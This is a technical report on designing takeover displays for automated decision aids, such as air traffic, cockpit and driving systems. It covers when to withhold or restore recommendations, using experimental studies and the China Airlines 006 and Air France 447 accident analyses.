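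On the conditions for which the AI was mostly wrong, the clinicians' treatment decisions were right 62 per cent of the time before they had the AI, 50 per cent with its wrong estimates on the screen and 55 per cent when it withheld them. Withholding the estimates therefore recovered only five of the 12 percentage points lost by showing them. The difference between 55 and 62 could be due to chance, but the change in the kind of error was clearer. Clinicians failed to give 42 per cent of the treatments that patients needed when the AI withheld its estimate, compared with 31 per cent when they worked alone. They seem to have taken a withheld estimate as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it wasn't one.

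Missed treatments rose by about 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by two points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not design the study to compare these groups, so this is only weak evidence that familiarity helps. The AI also kept showing its other estimates, which may have drawn attention away from the missing one. Removing the recommendation for one pair of aircraft while keeping those for the others could have the same effect.

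In the study by Bondi and colleagues, telling people that the model had handed over the photograph, without showing them its answer, raised accuracy from 58.4 to 61.9 per cent. They suggest that people expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder. A message that advice is unavailable can therefore improve or worsen performance, and the only way to find out which is to test the message that operators will see. In the air traffic example, if removing the recommendation left controllers at 0.70 instead of 0.75, the threshold would fall from 0.625 to 0.50.

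Each person should face only one surprise takeover, because after the first they expect another and watch the aid more closely. An experimenter can add more takeovers to learn how practised operators behave, but should analyse the later takeovers separately from the first.

The test also needs several types of failure. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews a 1968 experiment in which pilots monitored an autopilot during simulated landings. They missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only five of 216 in which it slowly steered off course. A test with only the second kind would have made the pilots look much more alert. In another experiment the paper describes, maritime students took more incorrect actions when a fully automated system diagnosed a fault than when they had to enter readings into an interactive system, although both systems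 gave the same advice. The value of aw therefore depends on the whole procedure, and a mock-up that shows the same words may give a different value.

Finally, the participants should be people who do the job, with their normal training on the aid. Students would probably have a lower a0, which would lower the threshold and make the recommendation look more useful than it would be in a control room.

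### How many operators a test needs

A test needs many operators because each one can be surprised only once. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 0.75 to 0.50 at the usual level of significance, it needs about 58 operators in each of the two groups. Detecting a rise from 0.75 to 0.90 takes about 100 in each. A test can therefore easily be large enough to show that wrong advice does harm but too small to show that correct advice helps. Jabbour and colleagues used simulations to set a target of 250 clinicians for detecting a 10-point fall, even though each clinician handled several cases.

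Few employers can spare that many controllers, but a smaller test may still be enough. With 40 operators in the group that sees wrong advice, a measured aw of 0.50 has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.35 to 0.65. If the other two accuracies are exact, the threshold is between 0.40 and 0.73. A recommendation with a q of 0.95 is worth showing wherever the threshold falls in that range, but the test can't establish whether one with a q of 0.675 is. Measuring how close the aircraft came to each other, as well as whether they stayed apart, provides more information from each operator.

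Rare disasters are a harder problem. Suppose 60 operators take over with the recommendation on the screen and none of them causes a harmful outcome. If the true probability of harm is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^60. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

A design that harms someone in almost one takeover out of 20 could still pass this test without harming anyone. When no trial ends in harm, dividing three by the number of trials gives a rough upper limit on the harm rate, so showing that harm occurs in fewer than one takeover in 1,000 would take about 3,000 harm-free trials. Ten operators with six takeovers each do not provide 60 independent trials, because one careful operator can contribute six good results.

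### Correcting the estimates in service

Once the system is in use, every takeover provides evidence about q. The log should record the fault that engineers later found, the recommendation at the moment of takeover, whether it was on the screen, what the operator did and the outcome. Someone who doesn't know the outcome can then replay the traffic and judge whether the recommendation was correct. The aid should save the recommendation even if the fallback hides it, because otherwise nobody can tell whether hiding it was right.

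A designer can combine old and new evidence by treating the original estimate as if it came from a certain number of takeovers. Suppose the designer estimated q at 0.675 and gives that estimate the weight of 20 takeovers, 13.5 of them with correct advice. The advice was then correct in 15 of the first 30 real takeovers. The new estimate is (13.5 + 15) ÷ (20 + 30) = 0.57, which is below the threshold of 0.625, so the recommendation should come off the screen unless the system can identify the cause. A designer with little confidence in the original estimate should give it less weight.

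An estimate of q from incident reports alone will usually be too low, because people report takeovers when something has gone wrong and seldom when a controller followed good advice and the aircraft passed safely. The log therefore needs to include uneventful takeovers. Incident reports are more useful for finding causes that the original analysis missed, especially shared sensors.

The log can also correct the accuracy figures, but less reliably. If the display shows recommendations only after certain faults, comparing operators with and without advice would confuse the effect of the advice with the effect of the fault. Operators also change how they use an aid as they learn how it behaves, so the simulator test is worth repeating with people who have used the aid for a year. After a major software update, the old values of q for software faults no longer apply, but the record for a broken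 data link may still be valid if the update did not change the aid's calculations.

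## What to display at the moment of takeover

Whether or not the designer keeps the recommendation, they still have to decide what else to display. Operators can make little use of a recommended manoeuvre if they don't know who has control or which readings are false, but everything on the screen takes time to read. The order below starts with the items operators need to understand the others. It is partly a matter of judgement, because each experiment in this section tested only one or two of the items.

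| Content | What it prevents | What it costs in attention |
|---|---|---|
| Who has control | The operator and the automation both acting, or neither | Very little, if a sound comes with it |
| What has failed | Rejecting good advice, or trusting data that share the fault | One line to read, and a false trail if the diagnosis is wrong |
| The present state, with suspect data marked | Acting on a false reading | Little for one mark, but a lot if half the readings carry one |
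| What the automation was doing | Losing a correction that stops when the automation does | A list to read, unless it contains only unfinished actions |
| Limits not to cross | Escaping one danger by entering another | Less attention for everything outside the marked area |
| Possible actions | Delay while the operator thinks of a manoeuvre | Time to check each action, or the risk of not checking |

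### Control and the cause of the failure

Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues (2019) note in *Rolling Out the Red (and Green) Carpet* that a sound or vibration gets attention quickly, while pictures and speech are better for explaining a situation. The alarm therefore needs a short message with it, such as "You have control. The aid will send nothing." "Aid failed" is a poor message because it leaves the controller unsure whether the aid might still send an instruction to an aircraft.

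Under the FAA standard, designers should let users tell a fault in the input data from a fault in the calculation. Its example is a program that predicts conflicts using data from two radars, where either radar or the program could be wrong. The controller needs this distinction to know whether to doubt the radar labels as well as the aid. If the system cannot identify the cause, it should report the cause as unknown, because a wrong diagnosis presented as certain would lead the controller to check the wrong thing.

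### Data integrity and risk

A display can show no danger because there is none, or because a sensor has missed it. *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation* (Kondratyev, Khekert and colleagues, 2026) describes a ship steering and mooring system that distinguishes between these possibilities. The system estimates how dangerous the situation is and separately calculates a protection level, an upper bound on the error in its estimate of the ship's position. The largest acceptable error is 2 metres in the channel and half a metre during final docking.

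A single safety score could give the same middling value to two different cases. If the ship seems to be 3 metres from the quay and its position is accurate to within 20 centimetres, the risk is high but the data are sound, so the automation may be right to act by itself. If the ship seems to be 20 metres away but its position could be wrong by 25 metres, the risk looks low, but the operator should not trust that estimate.

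In 40 runs over five days, the researchers introduced 16 sensor faults. The system detected faults in about three seconds on average and moved authority towards the operator when the data became unreliable. No run involved unsafe autonomous operation, although in one docking run with combined faults the system aborted at five decision points in a row. The study did not measure workload, trust or usability. It shows that a system can calculate integrity separately from risk, but not that operators make better decisions when they see both.

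The conflict warning shows the controller that aircraft A and B are at risk, while a mark on C's altitude shows that the altitude itself may be wrong. If two sources disagree about C's altitude, the label could read "37,000 or 39,000". Blanking it would hide the useful fact that C is probably at one of the two.

### What the automation was doing: China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost thrust. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the captain left the autopilot on while the flight engineer tried to restart the engine. With more thrust on the left, the aircraft tended to turn and roll right. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it held the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further left.

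| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, then back to centre within four seconds | 64° right |

The captain was watching the airspeed fall. At 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. Disconnecting it also removed its left correction, and the aircraft rolled onto its back and dived. He regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the clouds. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

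The autopilot's solution was not useful to the captain. It held the wheel to the left, which increased drag and slowed the aircraft further, when left rudder would have been a better correction. But the wheel's position was the clearest evidence of what was wrong. It showed that something was pulling the aircraft to the right, that the autopilot had reached the limit of its correction, and that nothing would oppose the pull once the autopilot disconnected. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control.

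The wheel showed what the autopilot was doing the whole time, but pilots do not normally include it in their instrument scan, and the captain's hands were not on it. An alert when the autopilot reached its limit would have come 67 seconds before he disconnected it, with the wings still nearly level. He might have missed a number on a screen, since he also missed the bank on the attitude indicator, right beside the airspeed he was watching. The alert would have needed a sound, and the display at disconnection would have needed to repeat the warning with the message "Autopilot was holding full left".

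An air traffic aid can leave the same kind of gap. Suppose it turned aircraft D ten degrees left to pass behind another aircraft, then failed a few minutes later, before it was due to turn D back. Nobody sends the second instruction, and D flies on towards the edge of the sector. The controller needs to see unfinished actions like this one, and any instructions the aid prepared but never sent. They would be hard to find in a complete log of the last half hour.

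### Marking where not to go

Eriksson and colleagues tested how much information a takeover display should give a driver. Twenty-five people sat in a simulated car that drove itself at 110 km/h while they played a game on a tablet. Twelve seconds before the car would have hit a slow vehicle, the seat vibrated and they had to take over. Faster traffic was approaching in the left lane. Sometimes there was room to move over ahead of it; otherwise, the driver had to brake and wait.

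Each driver tried four displays. The first was the vibration alone, and the second added a blue sphere around the slow vehicle. The third showed a green carpet on the left lane when it was free, or a red barrier along the lane line when it was not. The last showed a green arrow pointing left to tell the driver to change lanes, or a red arrow pointing backwards to tell the driver to brake. In this report's terms, the carpet and barrier are status information and the arrow is a recommendation.

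| | Vibration only | Sphere | Carpet or barrier | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lane free: moved over in time | 96% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Left lane free: braked anyway | 12% | 33% | 3% | 7% |
| Left lane free: median time to first steering movement | 2.0 s | 2.3 s | 2.1 s | 2.1 s |
| Left lane free: median time to cross into it | 7.0 s | 6.7 s | 5.5 s | 5.5 s |
| Left lane blocked: waited for the traffic to pass | 77% | 79% | 85% | 84% |
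| Left lane blocked: median time to start braking | 3.6 s | 3.1 s | 3.3 s | 3.0 s |

None of the displays made drivers start steering sooner, but the carpet and the arrow then cut about a second and a half from the time drivers took to decide whether to move over. The arrow, which recommended an action, produced the quickest and strongest braking but did no better overall than the carpet, which gave only status information. The sphere drew attention to the obstacle without showing whether the next lane was free, and drivers braked unnecessarily a third of the time. So status information can work as well as a recommendation when it includes what the operator needs to decide, and can do harm when it only points out the problem.

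The differences in success are small. Each display had about 75 takeovers with the lane blocked, so the difference of eight percentage points between the barrier and the vibration alone amounts to six takeovers. An earlier experiment by Lorenz, Kerschbaum and Schumann (2014) had similar results. Eriksson and colleagues report that its display marked safe road in green and restricted road in red, and that drivers made better choices with the markings but did not react faster.

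Eriksson and colleagues showed drivers only correct cues and left wrong and missing ones to future research. But their drivers looked straight ahead more with the arrow, perhaps because they felt less need to check the left lane. The closest evidence on wrong cues is the icing experiment, where wrong commands led to more errors than wrong status information. A green carpet over an occupied lane could easily be as dangerous as a wrong arrow. A false red barrier usually causes a needless stop, although hard braking on a motorway has its own dangers. When the data are doubtful, a designer can therefore keep marking blocked areas and stop marking anything as safe.

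Air traffic displays can mark limits too. In *Augmented Visual Feedback*, Eisma, Borst and colleagues (2020) gave some of 24 engineering students a diagram around one aircraft that showed in red the speeds and headings that would lead to a conflict. Students with the diagram detected 93 per cent of conflicts, compared with 79 per cent for those without it, and took 2.5 seconds rather than 4.6. But they spent 57 per cent of their time looking at that aircraft, compared with 29 per cent for the others, and about half as much time on the second aircraft. Around a third of them also misread the diagram, reporting a conflict when the line showing the aircraft's speed and heading crossed the red area but ended outside it, which meant there was no conflict.

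Each picture contained just two aircraft, so the students lost nothing by looking away from the rest of the traffic. Doing so would be more harmful for a controller with twelve aircraft. Shading the blocked altitudes and headings for aircraft A alone, and only until its conflict is resolved, would limit that harm.

### Showing the aid's reasoning

A designer who displays a recommendation can also display the reasons for it. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested this with 193 people. Participants had up to a minute to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, considering travel time, fuel and how easily others could discover the vehicle. An aid recommended one vehicle as Plan A and offered the other as Plan B. Everyone saw the aid's final scores, and half also saw how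 it had calculated them.

People who saw the calculation decided faster and more accurately. It helped because the aid sometimes left out a hazard, such as a thunderstorm, or got its effect wrong, and the calculation exposed these mistakes. If the map showed that a storm would add 14 minutes and the aid had added 10, a participant could spot the error directly. This only works when people have a second source to compare with. If the map had shown the same wrong figure as the aid, the calculation would have looked correct.

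The benefit also depended on how accurate the aid was. The calculation stopped people from rejecting more good advice from an aid that was right 65 per cent of the time than from a better one. When the aid was right 90 per cent of the time, people still accepted its rare errors, probably because they had largely stopped checking. This is a problem for a fallback, since most operators come to a takeover after months with a reliable aid. The alarm might make operators check again, but the participants had no alarm.

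### Why confidence scores helped less

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students a similar task with an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. Showing more of the aid's reasoning again made decisions faster and more accurate, and reduced workload. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation, but this had no overall effect on how well they used the aid.

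The students did pay attention to the labels. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its correct advice and took longer. People can use a confidence score to judge when an error is more likely, but it doesn't help them find the error. Suppose 50 low-confidence recommendations include 30 correct ones and 20 wrong ones. Someone who rejects five more of each because of the label makes as many correct decisions as before.

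Confidence scores may still help in other tasks. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots flying in icing conditions were less prone to automation bias when they saw the aid's current confidence than when they knew only its overall reliability. However, the pilots commonly rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was correct. With two possible actions, rejecting all such advice helps only if it is wrong more than half the time.

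*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) tested an explanation and a confidence score in separate experiments. Students steered a ship to avoid a collision, using an aid that recommended turning left or right and was right in 28 of 32 cases. In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid considered safety, efficiency and the rules of the road, which favour passing behind the other ship. They followed its advice more often and performed better than students in an earlier study. In the second experiment, half the students saw the aid's confidence beside each recommendation, but this did not help.

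The first result is weaker than it looks because the researchers had also changed the aid. In the earlier study, the aid did not account for the rules of the road. Students followed its advice to turn left, which broke those rules, 63 per cent of the time, and its advice to turn right 89 per cent of the time. They may have followed the new aid more because its advice matched what they had learned, whether or not anyone explained it. But an explanation given in training takes up no attention during the takeover, so it is worth having even if the benefit is small.

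In the second experiment, students followed the aid less on harder problems. Pharmer and colleagues had expected them to rely on it more when they most needed help, but the aid made more errors on those problems, and the students trusted it less. Operators may likewise stop following an aid during a difficult takeover, even when it is still performing better than they would.

A confidence score is also less trustworthy after a failure, because it comes from the system that failed. An aid that wrongly records C at 39,000 feet may still give a high score to a climb to 37,000. Any score shown should account for the known fault, and if the designer can't calculate such a score, it is better to show none.

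### Old advice and alternative manoeuvres

If the display shows the aid's last recommendation, it should also show when the aid computed it, whether that was before or after the fault, and any suspect data the aid used. A label might read, "Computed 2 minutes ago, before the fault. Assumed aircraft C at 39,000 feet." The age should count from the calculation, because a screen that refreshes every few seconds can make old advice look new. The display should also remove the "accept" button so that the controller can't send the recommendation with one press.

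A label may still have little effect, judging by how often Skitka's students followed wrong instructions marked "Verify". Age is also hard to interpret, since two-minute-old advice may be useless for an airliner but still good for a slow chemical process. An expiry time is safer, because the designer can work out in advance how long a type of advice stays valid and have the display remove it then. Until it expires, the old advice belongs in a separate log, not where live advice normally appears.

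A designer can also show several manoeuvres instead of one. Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg give an example in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a design concept for air traffic control. The automation finds that a right turn would separate two aircraft most efficiently but would bring one of them too close to the neighbouring sector. A left turn avoids this but takes longer. The automation has no authority to negotiate with the next sector, so it gives the choice to the controller, who does. It also calculates the latest point at which the turn would still work, so the controller knows how long they have to decide.

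Two options take longer to read than one, and an operator with only a few seconds left can probably use only one. Both options may also depend on the same false reading. If C's altitude is in doubt, a climb to 37,000 feet and a climb to 38,000 could both fail for that reason. A climb and a turn are more useful together because they are less likely to fail for the same reason. The experiments by Gegoff and Tatasciore always offered two plans, so they don't show whether two are better than one.

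### Gradual handover

Handing over in stages gives the operator time to rebuild situation awareness before taking full control. Wisselmann (2014), a BMW project leader, lists a test of this among the company's simulator studies in *Take-Over Concepts for Highly Automated Driving*. Gold and colleagues had a self-driving car prompt its driver, six seconds before reaching a possible hazard, to start monitoring. A person might step into the road two seconds after the prompt.

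Drivers who only had to watch intervened after 4.2 seconds on average, and those who had to put their hands on the wheel after 3.9, a difference that could be due to chance. But 30 per cent of the drivers who only watched did not intervene at all, compared with 10 per cent of those with their hands on the wheel. The groups were small, but a car that keeps driving while alerting the driver may leave people unsure who should brake. A staged handover needs to state clearly at every stage who is in control.

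An early warning of a takeover can also help. Helldin and colleagues (2013) showed some drivers how close a self-driving car was to its limits as snow grew heavier. Drivers with this display looked at the road less but took over faster, in 1.9 seconds on average compared with 3.2 seconds for drivers without it. The display was a kind of confidence score, but it indicated when drivers would be needed rather than whether to believe an answer.

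China Airlines 006 suggests that another way to stage a handover is to reduce the automation's control input before disconnecting it. The procedure in the captain's training manual was to adjust the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, and only then disconnect the autopilot. If the captain had followed that order, disconnecting the autopilot would have changed little.

In air traffic control, an aid could hand over one conflict at a time. Nylin and colleagues propose something similar, in which the automation hands over a single decision when the controller's workload allows and continues to handle the rest. They developed the idea with a scripted traffic scenario and have not shown that controllers do better with it. The approach also assumes that the rest of the automation is sound. If a false altitude made the advice for A wrong, the aid may be mishandling every other aircraft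 near C, and the controller should take over all of them at once.

### A specimen screen

Suppose the aid stops because two sources disagree about C's altitude. The time available is how long the operator has to decide while still leaving enough time for the radio call and for A to move clear.

When the controller has ten seconds, a tone sounds and a voice announces, "You have control. A and B in conflict." The radar picture stays where it was, with all other traffic still visible, but A and B become brighter and a red line connects them. Beside A, a vertical scale is shaded from 36,000 to 40,000 feet, which covers both of C's possible altitudes, and red sectors mark the headings that lead towards B. C's label reads "37,000 or 39,000", and a tag on A reads "no instruction sent". The display removes the old recommendation and holds any further text until the controller has dealt with A.

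With ten minutes, the same picture has a panel beside it, with each line in a fixed place that the controller knows from training:

- **Control:** "You have control of all aircraft. The aid will send nothing."
- **Failure:** "C's altitude is unreliable. Two sources disagree. Advice has stopped."
- **Present state:** "A and B lose separation in 12 minutes. No other conflicts found, but C not checked."
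- **Unfinished actions:** "D is 10 degrees left of its route. Return not sent. A: no instruction sent."
- **Limits:** the same shading as on the ten-second screen. The controller can try out a heading or altitude for A and see where it leads before calling the pilot.
- **Possible actions:** "Ask C's pilot for altitude." There is no manoeuvre for A until the doubt about C is settled. The last recommendation is in the log, with its label.

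The line about A leaves out the altitude the aid had proposed, because repeating "37,000" would put the anchor back on the screen.

If the data link had broken instead, C's label would be normal and the first line would read "The aid can advise but cannot send. Use the radio." If the controller had ten seconds, the live manoeuvre would appear beside A, worded as the controller would say it to the pilot. With ten minutes, the controller would enter a manoeuvre first and then see the aid's proposal next to it.

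## Removing guidance and bringing it back: Air France flight 447

The specimen screen removes the recommendation once, when two sources disagree about C's altitude. A real sensor may recover and fail again several times in a minute, so the designer has to decide whether the recommendation should come back each time. On Air France flight 447, it did. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when its speed readings failed, probably because ice crystals had blocked the sensors. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, worked out what the pilots could see and published the results in their *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

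### How a flight director works

A flight director calculates how to steer an aircraft towards a chosen altitude, heading or rate of climb. On the A330 it normally shows this as two green bars in the middle of each pilot's main display. The horizontal bar shows whether to raise or lower the nose, and the vertical bar shows which way to bank. When the bars form a centred cross, the aircraft is on the calculated path. The bars show the orders the autopilot would carry out, so a pilot flying by hand gets live recommendations from the computers that run the autopilot. Pilots leave the bars on for most of a flight, but under the procedures they should switch the bars off if they choose not to follow them.

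The A330 measures its airspeed with three separate systems, and the guidance computers need at least two that they classify as valid. With fewer than two, the autopilot and the autothrust (which controls engine power) disconnect, and the flight director bars disappear. In 2009, a pilot had to press a button to re-engage the autopilot or the autothrust, but the bars reappeared by themselves once the data had been valid for about one second. The lights on the flight director buttons stayed on even while the bars were gone.

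### The sequence

The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were flying the aircraft in level cruise at 35,000 feet. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, Universal Time. The copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees in about ten seconds. BEA reconstructed when the bars were visible after that:

| Time | What the bars were guiding towards | What else was happening |
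|---|---|---|
| Until 2:10:08 | Cruise altitude | The copilot takes control and raises the nose |
| 2:10:17 to 2:10:21 | Cruise altitude | The aircraft is climbing |
| 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 | A climb of 6,000 feet a minute | The other copilot repeatedly asks him to descend |
| 2:10:42 to 2:10:43 | A climb of 1,400 feet a minute | The aircraft is above 37,000 feet |
| 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 | A climb of 1,400 feet a minute | The stall warning sounds continuously from 2:10:51 |
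| 2:12:52 to 2:12:58 | A climb of 1,400 feet a minute | The aircraft is stalled and falling fast |

The bars may also have appeared for a second near the end. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, then fell at around 10,000 feet a minute and hit the sea at 2:14:28.

When the flight director bars came back for the second time, they were in a mode that aims for a vertical speed. The target was 6,000 feet a minute, about the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing because the copilot had pulled the nose up. Neither pilot had chosen to climb at that rate, and neither mentioned the change of mode. BEA thought the copilot might have taken the bars as a way to hold the cruising level, when they were guiding him away from it.

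Bad data cannot explain all of this. From 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 the left-hand and standby airspeeds were both still wrong, so the computers must have accepted at least one false speed. But by 2:10:47, when the bars came back for their longest spell, the left and right speed systems were both giving the guidance computers correct airspeeds. The bars still pointed to a climb, although the aircraft was about to stall. If the computers had still been targeting 35,000 feet, the bars would have pointed down.

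The copilot also had no good speed reading to check the bars against. His colleague, trying to help, had switched the right-hand display to the third speed system, which was still blocked, so the speed it showed was wrong for about 20 seconds after the bars came back. Most pilots would assume that guidance on the screen uses the same data as the instruments around it, but here the two used different data.

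### Did the bars affect the pilot?

BEA gave three reasons why the automatic return probably played a role. First, disappearing and reappearing made the bars more credible, because a pilot who knows the system hides them when the data are bad can reasonably infer that the data are good when they come back. Second, the bars are green and in the centre of the display, so they attract attention, which may have affected how the copilot reacted to the stall warning. Third, a pilot has to read a separate line of text to discover that the mode has changed, which is hard to do while struggling to control the aircraft.

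The first reason applies well beyond aviation. If a display is designed to remove unreliable advice, operators learn that any advice still visible has passed a test, and they will probably trust it more than if the display never removed anything. The test then has to be good enough to justify that trust.

There is some evidence that the copilot followed the bars. In the seconds after the stall warning began, the nose stayed close to the position they indicated, on average slightly above it. At one point they could have led him to hold the nose up at about 12.5 degrees, a figure he may also have remembered from the stall procedure for take-off. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, so guidance to raise it may have made the warning seem false.

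But this evidence is indirect. The flight recorder did not store the positions of the bars, so BEA had to recalculate them from incomplete speed data. For part of the first minute, it could establish only the highest position that the horizontal bar might have reached. The recorded data would also look much the same if the pilot had held the nose up for some other reason. And the climb began before the bars first came back, so their return cannot have started the climb, though it may have helped to prolong it.

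BEA writes in its analysis that the flight director likely had an influence, but in its recommendations that it is not certain the crew followed the bars. The title of AINonline's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) makes a stronger claim than either. BEA lists the bars as one of six possible reasons why the crew did not act on the stall warning, and lists that failure as one of five contributing factors. The other factors include a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, poor coordination between two startled copilots, and the absence of any clear message that the airspeeds disagreed.

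### A warning that stopped when things got worse

The stall warning had a similar fault, and the evidence for its effect is a little more direct. The warning depended on sensors that measure the angle at which air meets the wing. To prevent false alarms, the aircraft's computers rejected those readings whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. Deep in the stall, the measured speed fell below that limit and the warning stopped. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he then pulled the nose back up and the warning stopped.

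The pilots could have taken the silence to mean that the danger had passed. Similarly, if the warning about A and B disappears because C's altitude has become unreliable, the controller may think the conflict is over. The display needs to show that the warning has been lost, perhaps by replacing it with "conflict check unavailable".

### What changed afterwards

The Airbus and Air France procedures for unreliable airspeed both required crews to switch off the flight directors so that they would not display misleading guidance. Both copilots noticed that they had lost the airspeed readings, but neither called for the procedure. BEA studied earlier cases of lost airspeed readings in cruise and found that those crews had apparently not used the emergency procedure either. A rule that relies on startled operators to remove bad advice will often fail, so the system should remove that advice automatically.

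BEA made two recommendations about the bars to EASA, the European aviation regulator:

- **FRAN-2012-047** called for a review of how the bars return after they disappear, including when the crew should have to act to bring them back. BEA argued that this would make the bars consistent with the autopilot and autothrust, and would prompt pilots to check the mode.
- **FRAN-2012-048** called for a review of what the flight director does when the stall warning sounds, so that the bars either disappear or give appropriate guidance.

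Such recommendations do not oblige EASA to change anything. According to its *2013 Annual Safety Recommendations Review* (2014), EASA closed 122 recommendations in 2013. It agreed with and acted on 34 per cent, partly agreed with 42 per cent and rejected 22 per cent. Since 2011 it has closed a recommendation as soon as it publishes the terms of reference for a new rule, which may be years before the rule takes effect. A closed recommendation is therefore not proof that the equipment has changed, so a designer who wants to know whether a fault has gone should look for the change itself.

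The mandatory changes dealt with the autopilot. In December 2010, before anyone had recovered the flight recorders, EASA issued a directive telling A330 and A340 crews not to reconnect the autopilot until the airspeed readings had been consistent with flight for 30 seconds. Reconnecting it too early could make the aircraft pitch up or down abruptly. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2017) explains that two airspeed readings can become similar while both are still wrong. The flight director bars then come back, and the crew can re-engage an autopilot that is working from false speeds.

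The 30-second rule still depended on the crew's memory and sense of time. Later directives, from 2011 onwards, required software that blocks the autopilot when airspeed is unreliable. The 2017 order required a newer version that is also better at detecting blocked angle sensors. Airlines that have installed it can delete several earlier procedures from the flight manual. The FAA estimated that the upgrade would take three hours per aircraft.

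This software does not seem to have changed the bars. The FAA's order describes their return as part of the problem, but the fix it describes blocks the autopilot. Also, the upgrade applies to the computers that move the control surfaces, while separate guidance computers produce the bars. Airbus may have changed the bars in some other way. An anonymous user in *AF 447 Thread No. 12* (2014), a discussion on a pilots' forum, wrote that the bars would no longer come back without crew action. The user gave no source, so the claim is too weak to rely on.

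A French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter in 2023. An appeal court convicted both companies in May 2026, and both appealed. The convictions do not in themselves show that the bars misled the copilot.

### How long should good data last?

The times in BEA's reconstruction make it possible to try out different rules. The first three returns lasted four seconds, ten seconds and one second, so a rule that required 15 seconds of good data would have prevented all of them. The fourth is harder to prevent, because by then two of the speed systems had recovered for good. The table shows how long the bars would have been visible during the 54-second stall warning under different rules, if the copilot had flown in exactly the same way:

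| Condition for the bars to return | Time of return | Seconds visible during the stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| Two airspeeds valid for 1 second (the actual rule) | 2:10:47 | 49 |
| Two airspeeds valid for 15 seconds | 2:11:01 | 39 |
| Two airspeeds valid for 30 seconds | 2:11:16 | 24 |
| All three airspeeds valid for 30 seconds | About 2:11:36 | About 4 |
| Two airspeeds valid for 30 seconds, and no stall warning | No return | 0 |

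These figures show that a longer wait cannot solve the problem alone. With two airspeeds, even the 30-second condition EASA set for the autopilot would have brought the bars back in the middle of the stall. The stall warning is a better test because it can reveal that the guidance is wrong even when the airspeeds are right. The copilot might well have flown differently without the bars, so the figures do not show that any of the rules would have saved the aircraft.

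Waiting also has a disadvantage, since the operator must work without guidance that may be good. For flight 447 the disadvantage would have been small. In BEA's simulation of what would have happened if the copilot had not touched the controls, the aircraft rolled slowly to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. He needed to keep the wings level and otherwise do very little for a minute or two, which is about how long this kind of icing usually lasts.

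A designer can set the waiting time by measuring how long false recoveries last, using recorded faults or the fault tests described earlier. If 95 per cent of false recoveries end within 20 seconds, a 20-second wait will screen out most of them. The clock should restart each time the data fail. After two or three failures, the system should stop offering guidance until the operator asks for it, because a fault that keeps coming back is probably still present. If the operator has less time left than the wait requires, the guidance should stay off until the emergency is over.

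### Who brings the guidance back, and how

Recommendations should come back only when the operator accepts them. The system can check the data, but the operator knows what they have done in the meantime and whether they still want the old goal. BEA's argument for requiring a button press is a judgement based largely on this accident, and its report includes no experiment comparing this design with automatic return. The main objection is that a button adds a task at a busy moment, and some operators will never press it and will lose good advice. These risks are usually smaller than the risk of unexpected advice in the middle of a manoeuvre, particularly if the operator has already found a way to cope without advice.

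Warnings are different because the controller can't ask for a warning about a conflict they haven't noticed. They should return automatically as soon as the data support them.

Making operators press a button to restore guidance is only useful if they think before pressing it. During the first minute, one of the copilots cancelled a caution light, and BEA thought this might have been a reflex because the button was lit. A lit "restore guidance" button could produce the same reflex. The display should therefore show what the guidance would aim for before the pilot accepts it, for example "Guidance available: climb at 1,400 feet a minute". A pilot trying to stay level would have a good chance of noticing that this was wrong.

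Before the system offers guidance again, it should check four things:

- The input data agree, and at least one source works differently from the rest, since sensors of the same design can all ice up together.
- The operator's own display shows the same valid data, so that they can check the advice.
- No active warning calls for the opposite action.
- The goal is one that a person chose. If the system cannot tell, it should ask for a goal and not adopt whatever the aircraft happens to be doing.

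Any change of goal or mode should appear in words next to the guidance and stay there until the operator acknowledges it. A sound can draw attention to the change but may not be enough. Another tone would probably have made little difference on flight 447, where an altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the continuous stall warning. BEA concluded that the noise had affected how the crew responded.

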